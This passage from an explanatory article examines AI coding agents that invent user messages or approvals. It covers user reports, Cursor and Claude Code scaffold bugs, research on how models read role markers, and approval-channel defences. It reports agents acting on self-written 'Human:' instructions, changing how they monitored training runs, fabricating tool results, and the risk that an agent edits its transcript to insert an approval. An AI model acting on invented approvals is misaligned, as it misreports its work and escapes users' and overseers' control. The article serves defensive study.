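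Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, reported a similar pattern the same month. He and a colleague had Claude Code monitoring training runs in a loop, with no one at the keyboard. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message headed "Human:" and acted on it, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs by following instructions in the message.

None of these accounts describes a model deliberately simulating the user, so they are not examples of a rehearsed reply being mistaken for a real one. The dispute is whether the model invented the user's turn or the scaffold wrongly labelled another message as the user's. Dwyer at first blamed the scaffold, which he thought was recording the model's internal reasoning as user messages. That would explain why the agent insisted that he had written them. Its insistence is weak evidence, however, because the agent answers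 from the same context that misled it.

Dwyer later added that readers had seen similar behavior with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, so a fault in one scaffold is less likely to be the whole explanation. He also said the problem seems to appear as a conversation approaches the limit of the context window. This fits both explanations, because models recall less reliably in long contexts, and a scaffold that condenses old messages could mislabel who wrote them.

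In one case from another product, the developers found faults on both sides. A May 2026 thread on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is titled *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, had offered its user several options. A message the user had not sent then appeared, with a date and time, choosing option B, and the agent responded to it.

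Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The program sometimes sent the model a message to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete. The model also repeated the labels that the program puts around user messages, and because the program did not neutralise those labels, the repeated text could look like a real message. The staff later wrote that the false "continue" messages had become much less common but that they were still tracking the invented user messages.

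Anthropic's release notes also describe a scaffold bug, fixed by June 2026, in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. The scaffold had mislabelled automated messages rather than the model's own words. After the fix, automated messages could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, which lets the agent take many actions without asking.

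By July, Anthropic had also changed Claude Code's background-task notices to say that no human input has occurred, to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This is the closest the company's notes come to confirming the users' accounts. The change is also consistent with the monitoring loops, since an agent that receives a notice while nobody is present may expect a person's message next.

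None of these sources measures how often the error happens. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not for months, and he points out that people may notice it only when the invented message causes trouble. Claude Code has many users who publish their experiences, so the number of reports about it is weak evidence of whether it makes the error more often than other agents.

Cancelled tool calls may be another trigger. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by an independent user who sells a guide to such failures, describes an entry in Claude Code's public issue tracker. According to the page, the model invented both tool output and a user instruction after the scaffold cancelled part of a batch of tool calls. The entry had 15 reactions by early June, which show that other people found the report relevant but not how many sessions went wrong.

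The summary and contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 include tests of prompt injection and several kinds of hallucination, but no test named for fabricated user turns. A developer could measure how often an agent fabricates them by comparing every instruction or approval it attributes to users with a log of what they actually typed. The developer could then check the raw record to see whether the model or the scaffold produced each false one.

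### How models read role markers

The scaffold's markers are supposed to show who wrote what. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far the markers do this inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five kinds of marker (system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a probe to identify the marker from the model's hidden states. Because the passages were identical, the probe could succeed only by detecting the marker's effect. They call the probability that the probe assigns to the user role "Userness".

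Next they applied the probe to messages from 200 real conversations, using four open-weight models. When they moved users' messages from the user marker to the tool marker, which labels text as tool output, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The wording of a message therefore influenced the probe much more than the marker did.

Ye and colleagues found a similar result for the model's own reasoning in a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The probe identified the reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when they put the entire conversation under the user's marker.

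Explicitly stating who is speaking also had an effect. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in web pages with 212 different wordings around it. Of these, 24% said the command came from the user, and they included every wording in the top 5% for Userness. In 1,000 trials, agents carried out the command 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

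Before chat models had special markers, people wrote headings such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to show the model whose turn it was. A model that has learned from such text may produce a heading itself and then treat what follows as the user's words. This could help explain simulated messages headed "Human:". The model may mistake a reply such as "That's enough, thanks!" for the user's even without a heading, because it sounds like something a user would say.

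Ye and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that, to the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being in that role. In one model, changing the marker lowered Userness from 99.7% to 87.6%, so the marker still had some effect. A linear probe also detects only one pattern in the hidden state, and the model may encode the true marker in a form that the probe misses.

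The experiment also differs from a fabricated user turn because Ye and colleagues moved real users' messages into tool output, whereas a model's invented reply usually appears in its own text, under the assistant's marker. None of the four models was a Claude model. A closer test would put the same "Yes, book it" under the user's marker, under the assistant's marker, and under the assistant's marker with a "Human:" heading, and measure how often the agent makes the booking.

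### Keeping simulated and real messages apart

A scaffold can stop generation as soon as the model produces the special token that opens a user's turn. This prevents the model from answering its own question in the user's place and adds almost no overhead, but it misses a heading written in ordinary text, such as "Human:". Stopping at that word too would cut off legitimate text, such as an interview transcript, and would still miss an invented reply with no heading. The scaffold would also have to neutralise any labels that the model copies from its prompt, as the Cursor case shows.

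For deliberate simulations, the scaffold can label the text as a prediction. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a label may not be enough if the text still sounds like the user. The model could instead write the prediction in the third person, for example "The traveller would probably accept the 11:40 but might ask about the fee." In another of their experiments, rewording imitation reasoning while keeping its meaning lowered the probe's probability for the reasoning role from 79% to 29%. The effect may be smaller for users' messages, which have no single style to remove, and nobody has tested it on simulated replies.

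Labels are more useful when scaffolds apply them consistently, and many scaffolds don't. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) analyzed 88 Claude Code threads and found that 86.7% of the 17,305 events under the user's role were probably not human input. Most of these were tool results or text that the program had inserted. The count comes from saved logs, and the model may receive further labels that distinguish a tool result from a typed message. Even so, a program that searched these logs by role for the user's approvals would mostly find text that no person wrote.

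Claude Code can also put some of this text under the system role. An incident report by Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) of LiteLLM, whose software relays requests to model providers, shows that by July 2026 Claude Code's requests included system-role entries among the conversation's messages. This separates the program's text from the user's, although the model may not treat it as a system message. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less as system text the later it comes in the context, and that adding system markers there made no difference.

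Labels are unnecessary if the simulation stays out of the agent's later context. The scaffold can run the simulation in a separate context and return only what the agent needs, such as a score for each candidate message after a rollout or the new draft after a single round of revision. The agent then chooses its next action without the simulated yes in its context.

An invented fact can remain in the draft even after the simulation is removed. If the simulated traveller mentions a noon meeting, the revised message might begin "Since you have a meeting at noon", and the model will later read that sentence as part of the real conversation. The scaffold could instruct the model to support every claim about the traveller with a message the traveller sent, and to turn any unsupported claim into a question. Without the simulation, the agent also cannot compare its prediction with the real reply,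 so a developer who wants that comparison has to store the prediction outside the context. These measures do not prevent the model from spontaneously fabricating turns, which happens without a simulation.

The strongest protection for important actions is to accept approval only through a channel that the model cannot write to. In the flight example, the traveller would press a button that approves one specific change, to the 11:40 for €75. The booking system would check for that approval and refuse the change without it. If the model wrote "Yes, book it" itself, under any marker, the ticket would stay the same. If the agent later switched to the 7:10 for €95, the old approval would not cover it.

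This depends on the scaffold delivering the approval correctly. The bug that let scheduled messages pass as keyboard input was a fault in this kind of delivery. Other programs can also interfere with it, including hooks, small programs that developers can attach to Claude Code to run before or after the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), a November update to cloud sessions in Cowork, another of its products, stopped hooks from replacing a user's answer to the agent's question, so the model now reads the original. Anthropic also blocked Claude Code from tampering with its own session transcripts in auto mode, since an agent that can edit the record of a conversation could add an approval to it.

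People also switch such checks off. Dwyer had disabled Claude Code's permission prompts, so no permission check came between the invented instruction and the article's publication. An approval channel also covers only the actions a developer chooses to protect. Claude Code did not need permission to give up on the missing flights or to check a training run less often, so an invented message could change its work without going through the channel.
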